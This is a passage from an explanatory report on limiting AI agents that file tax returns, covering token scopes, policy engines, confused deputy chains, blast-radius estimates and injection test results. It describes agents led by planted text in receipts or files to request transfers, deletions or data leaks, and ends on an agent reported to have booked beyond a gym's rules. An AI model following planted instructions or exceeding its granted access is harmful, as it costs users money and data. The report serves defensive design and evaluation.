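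A server's checks can also fail. If two web addresses trigger a superannuation transfer and the programmers forget to check requests to one of them, the agent can use that one. Programmers can find and fix such a gap by testing a finite list of functions, but they can't list every sentence that might persuade a model.

### Where to put the check

Surapani and colleagues identify at least six places to check a request, from a filter beside the model to the service that finally acts. Checks closer to the service are harder to bypass but can have less information about the task, and a check at the service itself may have little besides the credential and the request.

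The taxpayer's scope allows deductions with receipts, up to A$2,000 in total, so it needs checks in more than one of these places. The ATO's service can add up the deductions, but it cannot check whether a receipt exists for the A$180 boots because it has no access to her receipts folder. Only software on the agent's side can compare the deductions with the receipts, and it works only if every request has to pass through it. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that achieve this by keeping the credentials with an intermediary, so the agent can send requests only through that intermediary.

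The large cloud companies already sell some of the controls needed to check each request against the scope. Surapani and colleagues report that Amazon's permission system can restrict which groups of actions an agent may call, and that Google and Microsoft offer comparable controls. In all three, the service receiving the call can identify the agent, but not what the human user delegated or which task the call belongs to. If the ATO used these products, it could stop an agent from calling a superannuation function, but it would need another control to limit the agent to one taxpayer's 2026–27 return.

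That could be a separate policy engine, a program that holds the rules and answers yes or no. The service pauses each request and sends the engine the details, such as the taxpayer, the agent, the action, the record and the amount. It then carries out the engine's decision. Ibrahim and Li propose a design of this kind, in which the agent's limits are added to the rules that already apply to people. For the taxpayer's agent, the rule would come down to this:

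**Allow the request only if the taxpayer could do it herself, and her scope covers it, and the scope's conditions hold at that moment.**

All three conditions must be true, so a scope can never give the agent a power that she lacks. The existing rules for people also stay unchanged, which matters to an agency that has built them up over decades.

The policy engine can use facts that a token cannot contain. The authorization server fixes a token's contents when it issues the token, so the token cannot record that the agent has since lodged the return, but the engine can keep count of lodgments. The engine must process requests one at a time, because otherwise two lodgments that arrive together might both pass before it has counted either.

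### Expired, stolen and cancelled tokens

Some systems check an agent's permissions when it starts up and then reuse the result. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) warned against this in their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They explain that an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision, and they want a central policy engine to verify identity and permission for each request.

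They also call strict adherence to least privilege critical and want an agent's credentials to expire when the job is done. They would require an agent to get a new credential for each high-impact action, much as the taxpayer's agent must get a second token before it can lodge.

Expiry limits how long a mistake can last. The taxpayer's scope runs until 31 October, but the invented token lasts only 15 minutes. When it expires, the agent has to ask for another, and the authorization server can refuse if she has changed her mind. Surapani and colleagues note that a token can expire in the middle of a job, or outlast a job that the agent finished early. To avoid the second problem, the ATO should withdraw permission to edit the draft as soon as it has the return, even if the token hasn't expired.

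A basic token works for anyone who has a copy, so a thief could do a lot with one in 15 minutes. Binding the token to its holder prevents this. The agent's software signs each request with a secret key, and the service checks the signature against the "holder's key" line. Someone who copies the token from a log file cannot produce the signature. The secret key has to stay in software that the model cannot read, or planted text could cause the model to reveal it.

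Binding a token to an agent's key does not stop that agent from misusing the token. If a doctored receipt leads the agent to request a superannuation transfer, the agent signs the request with the correct key, and the signature check passes. Only the check against the permission list can then block the transfer.

The taxpayer also needs to be able to cancel the agent's access immediately. If the service checks only the token's signature and expiry time, it will keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires, and the agent could still lodge the return. Before accepting a lodgment, the service should check with the authorization server that the token is still valid. A slower response matters little for an action that happens once a year. A few minutes' delay in cancelling may be acceptable when the agent is only reading her income details.

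The United States has not settled these questions for its citizens either. In November, Amy Gleason, administrator of the U.S. DOGE Service, asked how people could limit an agent's authority, revoke its access and track which tools they had authorized, according to MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services*.

### When one agent asks another

The superannuation service refused the taxpayer's agent because it read that agent's token. It might not refuse the same request if the agent could get another program to send it.

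It may have the opportunity if people's personal agents come to deal with the government's own agents, as Sawade of the ATO expects. In *Mira is a milestone* (The National, 2026), a former head of Smart Dubai hopes for the same in the United Arab Emirates, with agents that deal with each other seamlessly and carry out routine transactions within limits the person has already set. Whether those limits still apply when one agent deals with another depends on what information the first agent passes to the second.

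Suppose the ATO ran an agent that took requests from personal agents and passed them to the right internal service. To help everyone, it would have a credential of its own that covered returns, payment plans and superannuation transfers for any taxpayer. The transfer that failed earlier could then go through:

1. The taxpayer's agent reads the doctored receipt and tries to transfer her savings. The superannuation service refuses.
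2. The agent sends a message to the ATO's agent: "My client wants to combine her superannuation in this fund. Please arrange it."
3. The ATO's agent confirms that the message comes from the taxpayer's own agent, which is true.
4. The ATO's agent sends the transfer request to the superannuation service with its own credential.
5. The superannuation service sees a trusted agent with permission to request transfers, and accepts.

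This is the confused deputy problem, in which a program with wide access is led to use it for someone who lacks that access. Nobody has stolen a password or forged a token. The ATO's agent is the deputy, and it is confused because it has authority from both the taxpayer's scope and its own credential, and it relies on its credential when it should follow her scope. The scope she set has failed, though she might still be able to stop the transfer in the ATO app if she has registered her phone through it.

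Surapani and colleagues describe a similar sequence in a company. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one message contains planted text asking for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own permission was read-only. The payment system makes the payment because it recognises the finance agent.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, whose permissions nobody has checked since it was deployed. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and, through the agent, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs show a trusted identity doing its usual job, which delays detection. In the ATO's logs, an attacker's transfer request would similarly appear as one more among thousands from the ATO's own agent.

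The deputy can also be a person. Gleason told her audience that she had used an AI agent to try to recover taxes wrongly withheld in the District of Columbia. The agent found that the city was waiting for a utility bill, got the bill, uploaded it and followed up with the city by phone. She had not yet confirmed that a refund would arrive. An agent on the phone sends no token, so the official who answers can check only what the agent tells them. A scope the ATO enforced online would not apply to a call unless its staff could look it up.

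### Passing on no more than the original scope

To prevent this, the ATO's agent should act with the taxpayer's authority instead of its own. Her agent sends its token with each request, and the ATO's agent exchanges that token at the authorization server for a new one that is valid at the next service. The new token names the taxpayer and both agents, and its permissions can be no broader than the original token's. When the ATO's agent then requests a superannuation transfer, the superannuation service refuses, as it did the first time, because the token doesn't permit transfers.

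The difference is easy to express with sets. Let *T* be the actions in the taxpayer's scope and *G* the actions that the ATO's agent could perform with its own credential:

- *T* = {read income details, save a draft, lodge the approved return}
- *G* = {read income details, save a draft, lodge a return, set up a payment plan, transfer superannuation}

If a service checks only the credential of the ATO's agent, a request from the taxpayer's agent can trigger any action in *G*. If the service also requires the taxpayer's scope, the request can trigger only actions in both sets, *T* ∩ *G*, which include no transfer or payment plan. Each further agent in the chain can remove actions from this set but cannot add any.

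Passing on a narrower scope is often better than passing on the whole scope. If the ATO's agent asks a second agent to check whether her employer's wage figure has arrived, the second agent needs permission to read one record, but not to lodge. Some token formats prevent an agent from passing on a wider scope than it received. With Macaroons, for example, an agent can add restrictions to a token before handing it on, such as a time limit or a single permitted service. Zhou and Zhang note that some newer systems use a model to choose the narrower scope. The model may choose badly, but the cryptography still prevents it from choosing a scope wider than the original.

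A stricter design would give the ATO's agent no standing power over taxpayers' accounts. It could act only with the tokens that people's agents sent it, so it would have no wider authority for anyone to exploit. Surapani and colleagues consider this the cleanest solution to the confused deputy problem, but they found no agent system that applies this design all the way from the human user to the final service.

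Any of these designs fails if a single service skips the check. Microsoft advises that every service along the chain check the permissions again on each call, because the weak point will be any service built on the assumption that another has already checked them. If the superannuation service made an exception for requests from the ATO's own agent, the five steps would work again.

The services also have to interpret the scope in the same way. If the ATO's agent sends part of the job to Services Australia, Services Australia has to be able to interpret "read income details, 2026–27". Centrelink works with reporting periods and fortnights of pay as well as financial years, and a careless translation could turn permission to read one year's income into permission to read everything. Surapani and colleagues find no widely adopted vocabulary for such limits, and they describe the agreement on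 narrowing scopes as an intuition shared by a few early papers. OAuth suits one handover better than a long chain, which requires several nested tokens, according to Ibrahim and Li.

Cancelling access also gets harder. Zhou and Zhang point out that a second agent can keep working after the first has changed its plan. If the taxpayer cancels her agent's access, the authorization server has to cancel every token it issued based on that access, including those held by government agents.

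Zhou and Zhang stress that permission to read a document does not imply permission to send it to someone else. The taxpayer's agent may read her receipts, which could include a pharmacy bill or a union membership, but the ATO's agent needs only the deductions. Her agent must also be sure who it is talking to before it sends anything. South and colleagues recommend that both agents prove their identity, and give the example of a fake hospital agent that submits false insurance claims. A scammer could similarly pose as the ATO's agent to collect tax details.

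### Lodgment and debt recovery inside the agency

Passing on the taxpayer's scope works for things she asks for, but it doesn't apply to debt recovery, which agencies carry out under their own legal powers. If an agency used AI agents to recover debts, officials would have to write the agents' scopes themselves.

Information Age reported that Thorpe of Services Australia had questions even about agents that work only inside an agency: whether they belong on the organisational chart, who is responsible for deploying them and how to check work done at machine speed. Separate credentials would settle a small part of these questions, because each agent would have a named owner and a list of permitted actions.

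Suppose an agency had one agent to process lodged returns and another to recover debts. The lodgment agent would read documents from millions of strangers, some of which might contain text planted to mislead it. If both agents used the same credential, a misled lodgment agent could start recovery against someone or cancel the sender's debt. With its own credential, the lodgment agent could record a return and its assessment but could not start, change or stop the recovery of a debt. The recovery agent would read the assessment as a figure in a fixed field and would never read the taxpayer's attachments. An official would approve any step that takes money.

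The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this kind of separation, with strict controls wherever one agent hands work to another. Their example is a customer-support agent that sorts enquiries and looks up accounts. Its owner adds a third-party scheduling tool without reviewing the tool's permissions. An attacker takes over the tool and uses permissions that the system checked only at start-up to reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Separate credentials would have made it much harder to reach those agents, though they would not have kept the attacker out of the first one.

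Separation can erode when teams expand what an agent does. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent permission to read, later want it to fix the problems it finds, and grant it broader access than it needs. An agency could easily do this with debts. If a lodgment agent notices an old debt, staff might let it arrange repayment as well, to avoid writing a second scope. That would put debt powers back within reach of anyone who can submit an attachment. Microsoft adds that when several agents share a secret credential, nobody can tell which of them acted, and cutting off one is slow.

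### Is a tax return a low-risk task?

Before organisations apply any of these controls, the Five Eyes guidance advises them to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. It is advice to governments and companies, so it does not bind the taxpayer, but the ATO would have to consider it before opening its services to her agent.

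A tax return does not meet the second half of that condition. It contains her income, tax file number and bank details, and the supporting receipts may reveal her health or politics. A narrow scope lets the agent see less of this information, but what it can still see is not harmless.

A better case for calling the task low-risk is that many returns are simple and repetitive, the ATO fills in much of the form, and taxpayers can amend their mistakes. The guidance asks organisations to judge each action by its likely impact and by whether they can reverse it, and the steps of the job differ a good deal on that test. Saving a draft changes nothing outside the draft. Lodging makes the taxpayer legally responsible for the figures and can affect money she owes or receives, so it is hard to call low-risk even when the amounts are small.

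Later, the guidance is less absolute and recommends human approval before high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never handled them. The agencies may intend this as a second safeguard, or they may expect organisations to go beyond the advised limits. They also suggest starting with limited access and expanding it as experience grows. But they want organisations to begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and, until security practices mature, to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly.

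The Australian Government's advice to taxpayers, *How to use AI this tax time*, encourages people to use AI to get organised but tells them to "keep a person in charge of every figure you lodge". The taxpayer's scope could satisfy this if she actually reads the figures before approving them.

Taken literally, the Five Eyes guidance would keep agents away from tax returns. The most cautious agent that would still be useful could read the taxpayer's income details and prepare a draft return, but would have no permission to lodge it. The taxpayer would lodge it herself. The ATO could build this agent first, because it needs only the first of the two tokens.

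## How much damage the limit prevents

An agent that can only draft a tax return can do the taxpayer little financial harm. If it can also lodge the return, it can cost her money, and how much depends on what else it can access. She or the ATO can estimate the worst case before the agent acts, because the worst case depends on the agent's permissions, not on how it behaves.

### Adding up the worst case

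The estimate starts with a list of every action the agent could take with its access and the largest loss each action could cause. The blast radius is the sum of the losses that could all happen before the agent needs fresh permission. The definition in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also includes actions that other services would take on the agent's behalf. A warning in the agent's prompt does not reduce the sum.

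For the taxpayer, the sum looks like this:

| What the agent could affect | With her whole sign-in | With the scope enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Superannuation | A$150,000 | A$0 |
| Tax debt | A$8,000 | A$0 |
| Refund | A$2,500 | A$2,500 |
| **Worst case** | **A$160,500** | **A$2,500** |

Transfers to two different funds would move the same savings, so the superannuation counts only once. In a single morning, the agent could cause the damage in all three rows by moving her savings, committing her to repay A$8,000 on terms she cannot meet, and lodging a return bad enough to wipe out her refund. With the scope enforced, it could only lodge the bad return, so the worst case falls by A$158,000, or about 98%.

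The A$2,500 assumes the ATO caps the refund at the amount due. Otherwise the agent could invent deductions, claim a larger refund and leave her to repay the difference. The one-use token for lodging would cap the refund, provided the figures she approved are right. The full-access column also leaves out an inflated refund, so it is somewhat low.

Noyan's exposure measure is a similar sum, with risk weights in place of dollars. Dollars are easier for the taxpayer to interpret.

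Adding up losses one action at a time can miss harm that takes two actions. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and to send email outside the company. Neither permission alone lets the agent leak anything, but together they let it send the documents out. Similarly, if a taxpayer has no debts, changing her bank account on file doesn't lose her any money by itself, and neither does lodging a correct return, but doing both could send her refund to a stranger. The list of possible losses therefore needs an entry for the pair as well as one for each action.

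Muruaga's design compares each request with what the agent has already done in the session and refuses any request that would complete a forbidden combination. It also gives the agent a damage budget. The people who run the system score each resource from 0 to 1 for the damage it could do, and the agent uses up part of its budget as it acts. At any moment, its maximum blast radius is the following set:

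**{*r* in *R* : blast(*r*) ≤ β_max − β_used}**

Here *R* is the set of resources in the agent's scope, blast(*r*) is the score of resource *r*, β_max is the total budget and β_used is the part already used. Suppose the budget is 0.5, and the scores are 0.1 for the tax return, 0.4 for payment plans and 0.9 for superannuation. The agent could not use the superannuation, even if it were in the scope by mistake, because its score exceeds the budget. The agent could use the return and then a payment plan, which would exhaust the budget. The protection depends on sensible scores. If someone carelessly scored superannuation 0.3, the limit would let the transfer through.

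### What a superannuation transfer could cost her

The agent could move the A$150,000 account, but she would probably lose much less, because an online transfer only moves the money to another fund. The ATO's online service displays only eligible accounts as destinations, and a recently opened account may not appear until its fund has reported it. Funds sometimes contact the member to verify a transfer, and they can refuse one that breaks their rules. This would be a slow and unpromising way for a thief to get cash.

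Her more likely losses are higher fees and lost insurance. If the new fund charged one percentage point more, the move would cost her A$1,500 in the first year. She would also lose any tax deduction she meant to claim for personal contributions, unless the old fund had acknowledged her notice of intent before the transfer. The insurance might be worth more to her family than the balance. Her loss could therefore be far below A$150,000 or, in the worst case, above it.

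Under the First Home Super Saver scheme, people buying a first home can also withdraw voluntary superannuation contributions before retirement, up to A$15,000 from any one year and A$50,000 in total, plus earnings, according to the ATO. They start the process in ATO online services through myGov, so an agent with the taxpayer's full sign-in access could start it too. The ATO's *First Home Super Saver scheme data* (2025) shows 15,200 payments worth A$303.6 million in 2024–25, or about A$20,000 each. A taxpayer who was ineligible or had made no voluntary contributions would have no money at risk through the scheme. To steal a withdrawal, an attacker would also have to get it paid into the wrong account.

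She already owes the A$8,000, so a similar caveat applies. The agent could change when she has to pay it and leave her with extra interest, but it could not make her owe it twice.

These choices affect the percentage. If the superannuation row counts only a A$50,000 first-home withdrawal, the worst case with full access is A$60,500 and the scope removes about 96% of it. If the row counts only the A$1,500 in extra fees, the worst case is A$12,000 and the scope removes about 79%. The 98% figure is correct only as a measure of the money the agent can reach.

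### What the sum leaves out

This calculation puts the cost of reading her records at A$0, although she might mind a leaked tax file number or pharmacy bill more than a lost refund. The scope limits how much of her data could leak, but some still could. The calculation also leaves out any penalties for a false return and the hours she would spend on the phone fixing things.

If the agent leaves out a deduction, the taxpayer can amend her return and get the A$2,500 back, so her loss may last only a few weeks, while a leak of her records is permanent. The A$2,500 is also only one taxpayer's loss, and a fault that affected thousands of returns would multiply it.

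### Worst case and expected damage

The worst case measures what could happen, without regard to how likely it is. To estimate the average damage per job, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adapts a formula that banks use for bad loans:

**expected damage ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius**

In lending, severity is the share of the exposed money that the bank loses. Suppose for simplicity that the taxpayer loses all of it each time. Suppose also that an agent with full access has a 0.1% chance of making an unwanted superannuation transfer, a 0.5% chance of making an unwanted debt arrangement and a 4% chance of lodging a return that wipes out her refund. The expected damage per job is A$150 from the transfer, A$40 from the debt arrangement and A$100 from the return, or A$290 in total. The scope removes the first two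 amounts and leaves the A$100, which cuts the expected damage by about 66%.

These probabilities are invented, but they show why the scope can reduce the worst case much more than the expected damage. The scope prevents rare, highly damaging accidents but not the ordinary mistakes of the job. If the probability of a bad return were above 4%, the scope would remove an even smaller share of the expected damage, while the worst case would still fall by 98%.

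Longer jobs are riskier because the agent has more chances to go wrong. If the chance of a harmful action is *h* at each step, the chance of at least one in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. With a one-in-a-thousand chance per step, a 40-step job has about a 3.9% chance of at least one harmful action, and an 80-step job about 7.7%. That is slightly less than double, although *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* describes the increase as more than proportional.

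Nobody has a reliable value for *h*, because harmful actions are rare in normal use and attackers change their methods to get around whatever has stopped them before. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) summarises a test of 27 models in which the cheaper models attempted unauthorized actions in about 60% of cases on average, against 19% for the flagship models. But price is a poor guide to how a model will respond to an attack. When Kodathala (2026) tried eight attacks on 15 models in *aiAuthZ*, the models refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused half. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), carefully crafted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash in one of two settings.

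A developer can change the probability of harm by updating the model, and an attacker can change it by rewording a malicious receipt, but the worst case stays the same until somebody changes the agent's permissions. Zhou and Zhang recommend that evaluations examine both how agents behave and which unauthorized effects their access would still allow.

### Replaying the same request with different permissions

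Text planted in a receipt can lead the model to request a superannuation transfer, but the savings move only if a service carries out the request. The manipulated decision and the executed action are separate events, but most tests of agents report only the final result. They usually rerun the model under each set of permissions. The model might request to delete a file in one run and to read it in the next, so a difference in harm could come from the model's choices as well as from the permissions.

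In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) removed this ambiguity by recording each request and replaying it unchanged. The experiment used 128 written scenarios, divided equally among files, calendars, email and payments. In each domain, the planted text was written to make the agent destroy something, disclose information, cause an effect outside the task or gain more authority. Five small models that run on a local computer each attempted every scenario ten times.

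Each run began with a legitimate task, such as reading a file called report.txt and giving a summary. The model fetched the file and received text containing a planted instruction, for example to delete report.txt. Hagverdiyev recorded the model's next request and sent it to the service under four kinds of access, resetting the files and accounts each time:

- a token with no limits on actions or records;
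- a token limited to the task's actions and records;
- a token with the same limits, tied to a secret key that the agent holds;
- the same limits, enforced by a separate policy engine.

In one run, the model Gemma 3 4B followed the planted instruction and requested the deletion of report.txt. The service deleted the file under the unlimited token and rejected the request under the other three. In another run, the task was to read inventory.csv, but Gemma requested payroll.csv. Under the unlimited token, the service returned the payroll file, which leaked the information without changing anything in the system.

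Hagverdiyev counted an execution as harmful if the request was outside the scope and the service carried it out. The percentages below are shares of the valid decisions each model made after reading the planted text.

| Model | Out-of-scope requests chosen | Harmful executions under broad access | Harmful executions under each scoped condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 of 1,280 (35.5%) | 0 |
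| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 of 1,280 (37.8%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 of 1,267 (36.7%) | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 of 1,277 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 of 1,270 (8.9%) | 0 |
| All five | 2,054 | 1,649 of 6,374 (25.9%) | 0 |

The models chose 2,054 out-of-scope actions. The scope did not improve their choices, but it stopped the service from carrying out the 1,649 actions that would have succeeded under broad access. The other 405 failed even with broad access, for reasons such as a wrong calendar name, so they do not count as actions the scope prevented. The scoped services also let through all 2,463 permitted requests that the models made at this stage.

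The secret key and the policy engine did no better than the plain scoped token, because this part of the experiment didn't include situations where they add protection, such as token theft.

A working scope check should produce a zero, as Hagverdiyev acknowledges. The zero also results partly from the definition of harm, which excluded any action inside the scope, so it provides no evidence about in-scope damage. An agent that entered a false deduction on the right return would have passed the test. In an earlier pilot, an agent made a legitimate payment twice, and the scope allowed both payments because it did not limit how many times it could be used.

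The experiment was also easier than real life because Hagverdiyev supplied the correct scope for each task. In practice, the taxpayer or the ATO would have to write the scope and could get it wrong. The scenarios were synthetic and in English, and the five models were far smaller than the ones most people use.

### What the models did after a refusal

Each refusal went back to the model, which then made one more decision. None of these decisions led to a harmful execution. Hagverdiyev counted a decision as a safe continuation if the model took a permitted action that succeeded or used no tool. With the plain scoped token, Qwen3 continued safely after all 113 refusals, Gemma after 595 of 636, and Mistral after 83 of 154.

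A model that gives up counts as safe under this measure, and Hagverdiyev did not score the final answers. The taxpayer's agent would count as safe even if it stopped after the refusal and never lodged her return. The result does suggest that a refusal need not lead to a second harmful attempt, though a model with only one extra decision has little opportunity to look for a way around the limit.

A smaller test did score whether the agent completed its task. It ran an agent built on Llama 3.2 3B on three banking tasks and three calendar tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted text can divert agents in simulated workplaces and bank accounts. With planted text present, the benchmark recorded a successful attack in 11 of 24 runs under broad access and none of 24 under the scope. The agent completed the user's task in 5 runs under broad access and 6 under the scope.

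Even without planted text, the agent completed only 9 of 24 tasks under each kind of access. The scope therefore did not noticeably reduce the agent's usefulness, though such a low completion rate left little room for a reduction. The agent often failed before it reached the attack, so it read the planted text in only 15 of the 24 broad runs and 17 of the 24 scoped ones. The 11-to-0 result agrees with the main experiment but adds only modest support.

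### Tests with stronger models

Hagverdiyev also tested two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3, through their providers. After reading planted text, Luna made 253 valid decisions and Muse Spark made 234, and neither chose an out-of-scope action. The scope check therefore had nothing to stop, so these tests don't show whether it works. The results suggest that both models resist simple attacks, but more persuasive planted text might have succeeded.

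In *AgentCap*, Suresh and Gao (2026) had more success in getting a strong model to act on malicious instructions. Their software checks every request before a tool carries it out and issues a short-lived token for that request alone. For sensitive details, such as who receives a payment, it also checks where the information came from. It rejects a payment if the account number appears only in untrusted text, but accepts a number that the user supplied. They wrote the rules from the descriptions of the tools and tasks, and finalized them before running the attacks. Besides AgentDojo, they used InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks that try to steal data or cause direct harm.

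| Model and benchmark | Successful attacks, without and with the check | User tasks completed under attack, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

These figures are better evidence than Hagverdiyev's for the kind of agent a taxpayer might use, because GPT-5.4 followed the planted text in a third of the AgentDojo attacks until the check stopped it. Suresh and Gao ran each combination only once, so small differences may be chance. The results for GPT-4o also show that the zeros are not guarantees.

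Some of the remaining GPT-4o attacks aimed only to make the agent tell the user something false, which involves no request to a service. A tax agent could falsely tell a taxpayer that she has no debts, and no scope check would detect it. Other attacks exploited gaps in the rules, although the software enforced those rules correctly. These attacks changed a detail that the rules did not protect, or brought in a false value through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted.

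Muruaga inserted the attacker's request directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so that a strong model's resistance to attacks could not make the permission design look more effective than it was. In AgentDojo, attacks meant to leak data succeeded between 75% and 100% of the time without the design and never with it. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation attacks. The design does not check the details of each call, so a harmful request of a permitted type can still get through.

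The amount and the recipient matter most in the taxpayer's case. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested requests that changed the amount or recipient but kept the action the same, and ordinary permissions let every one through. A scope that allowed the taxpayer's agent to "lodge returns" without specifying the figures would have the same weakness, and her worst case would no longer be limited to A$2,500.

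Sharma and colleagues propose that each service work out from the user's written task exactly which requests to expect. Their system asked the user for permission before allowing any of the 634 unauthorized requests they tried, so a careless user could still have approved them. It ran all 100 legitimate tasks without asking when the descriptions were complete, but only 71 with the original wording, because the other 29 descriptions left out details such as an amount.

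Stricter checks also block more legitimate work. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, used a model to write a plan from the user's request and then checked every action against it. On old GPT-4o logs, the full check reduced the attack success rate from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it flagged something in 40% of harmless tasks. A looser version, which let the agent look things up freely and did not enforce the order of the steps, blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks and let 4.3% of attacks succeed. These estimates assume that a blocked agent finds no other route. A live trial with a current agent could not test them because no attack succeeded even without the check.

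Kodathala's authorization software stopped every attack that got past the 15 models. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, it blocked all seven requests that served an attacker, but also one legitimate payment to someone the user had never paid before. The taxpayer would have the same problem if she opened a new bank account in June and wanted her refund paid there. The agent's scope allows only the account already on file, so she would have to make the change herself.

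## When the limit is missing or fails

Scope checks did well in tests where the agent could act only by sending requests through them. An agent can bypass any such check if it works in the taxpayer's browser under her sign-in, or if it finds a flaw in the service itself. In either case, an out-of-scope request would still go through even if the taxpayer had a sensible limit.

### An agent in her browser

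Suppose the taxpayer gets tired of waiting for official access and installs an agent that can operate her web browser. Slightly simplified, this is what happens:

1. She signs in to myGov herself and opens the ATO's online services.
2. The ATO's server sends her browser a session cookie, a long random string that identifies her signed-in account.
3. She types an instruction to the agent: "Only lodge my return."
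4. The agent reads the page and clicks. Her browser attaches the cookie to each request, just as it does when she clicks.
5. The server looks up the cookie, finds her account and checks what the account holder may do.
6. The server carries out the request.

If the agent opens the "Super" menu and fills in a transfer form, the last three steps run the same way. She is entitled to transfer her superannuation and the cookie is hers, so the server would accept the request. It would accept a payment plan for her A$8,000 debt for the same reason. Her instruction went to the AI model in step 3 and never reached the ATO. Unless she has to verify the transfer in the ATO app, her A$150,000 is protected only if the model follows that one-sentence instruction.

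A stronger sign-in would not help. A passkey or a face scan proves that the right person started the session, and she did start it. Giving the agent her password would be worse, because the agent might then be able to open new sessions after she closed the browser.

The ATO could try to spot agents by their typing speed or technical details of the browser. But vendors can slow an agent's typing, and screen readers and other assistive tools also produce unusual patterns, so a strict filter would lock out some of the people it was meant to protect. Even if the ATO guessed correctly, it would know only that software was clicking, not what the taxpayer had authorized it to do.

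She can slightly reduce what the agent can reach by unlinking Centrelink from myGov before it starts. The agent could still reach her superannuation and tax debt, which share the ATO link with her return. It is safer to keep the agent out of the session altogether. She can give it copies of her receipts, let it work out the deductions, and then type the figures into the return herself. The agent could still give her a wrong number, but it could not submit anything.

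### The vendor's limits and the service's limits

The company that supplies the agent can also set limits, such as blocking certain web pages or making the agent stop and ask before certain actions. These limits differ from those a service can set mainly in who they apply to and how they fail.

| Limit | Who enforces it | Which agents it covers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked pages | The vendor | That vendor's agent | The list is out of date, or the agent has another way to send requests |
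| Confirmation prompt | The vendor | That vendor's agent | The software does not recognise a risky action, or the user clicks without reading |
| Second verification for risky actions | The service | Every agent, and the user too | The agent can read the verification code, or the user approves without reading |
| Scope check on the agent's own access token | The service | Every agent that uses a token | The agent uses the person's session instead |

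Vendors have better information about the task than the ATO does, because their software can read both "Only lodge my return" and the receipts, while the ATO receives neither. If the vendor puts its block in ordinary code outside the model, planted text can't get the agent past it, and the block works as a scope check on whatever passes through it.

Restricting an agent by website is difficult because designers lay out sites for people. Her tax return and her superannuation are on the same ATO site, so a vendor that blocks the whole site also blocks the task. Blocking selected pages works only if each function has its own page, and the ATO could rearrange those pages at any time. If the agent can also run programs on her computer, the browser's built-in controls may not cover requests those programs send.

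Either the model or a set of fixed rules must determine which clicks require a confirmation prompt. If the model does, a doctored receipt that tricks it into making a transfer might also trick it into treating the transfer as routine and skipping the prompt. Fixed rules would have to cover cases such as a button marked "Next" that, on one particular page, commits the user to something. A prompt written by the model could also be misleading, asking the user to "confirm your details" without saying that this will close their superannuation account.

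A vendor's limits also protect only its own customers, and the vendor has a commercial reason to interrupt those customers as little as possible. Someone who installs an open-source agent may have only the limits she sets up herself.

Limits set by the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) could cover every agent, but while agents share their users' sessions, any restriction on an agent also restricts its user. The ATO can require a second verification, add a delay or send an alert, but people acting for themselves will face these measures too. The verification must also go to something the agent does not control. A code sent by email offers little protection if the user has given the agent access to their inbox to look for receipts.

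### Tax agents who borrowed their clients' sign-ins

Human tax agents have already used clients' personal login details to access ATO services. *Tax agents warned against 'inappropriate use' of myGov* (Brownlee, 2019) reported that the ATO had found registered and unregistered agents doing this to lodge through myTax, the online form for people who prepare their own returns. The ATO said this breached the terms and conditions of its online services and threatened to refer offenders to the Tax Practitioners Board, which regulates the profession.

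Some of these tax agents had software trouble or were new and had not set themselves up properly, according to iTnews' *ATO crackdown on myGov rorts*. A minority were hiding that they had prepared the return. When an agent lodges through the professional system, the ATO can compare all of that agent's clients and notice suspiciously similar deductions. The same returns lodged through myGov look like the work of unrelated people. They were also easier to hide among the returns of self-preparers, who had lodged more than 3.5 million through myTax the year before, about a fifth of all electronic lodgments.

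AI agents in borrowed sessions would cause the same problem on a larger scale. If one product misread a rule and put the same false deduction into 10,000 returns, the ATO would receive 10,000 apparently separate mistakes. It might eventually find the pattern by matching data, as it said it would do to find the human offenders, but it could not search for the product by name.

The 2019 statement was about people who prepare returns for others, so it does not settle whether a taxpayer may let software use her session today. The ATO's reasons apply to software at least as well as to people. But in 2019 the ATO could tell tax agents to go back to the professional system, which they were already supposed to be using. A citizen's AI agent has no equivalent system, so a ban on shared sign-ins would leave the citizen to choose between breaking the rule and doing the work herself.

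### A gym that did not enforce its own rules

A service can correctly identify whose session it is handling and still accept a request that it should refuse. On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported on a man named Andrew who had asked an AI agent to book him into a popular morning gym class. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. It told him that it had secured places months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*.

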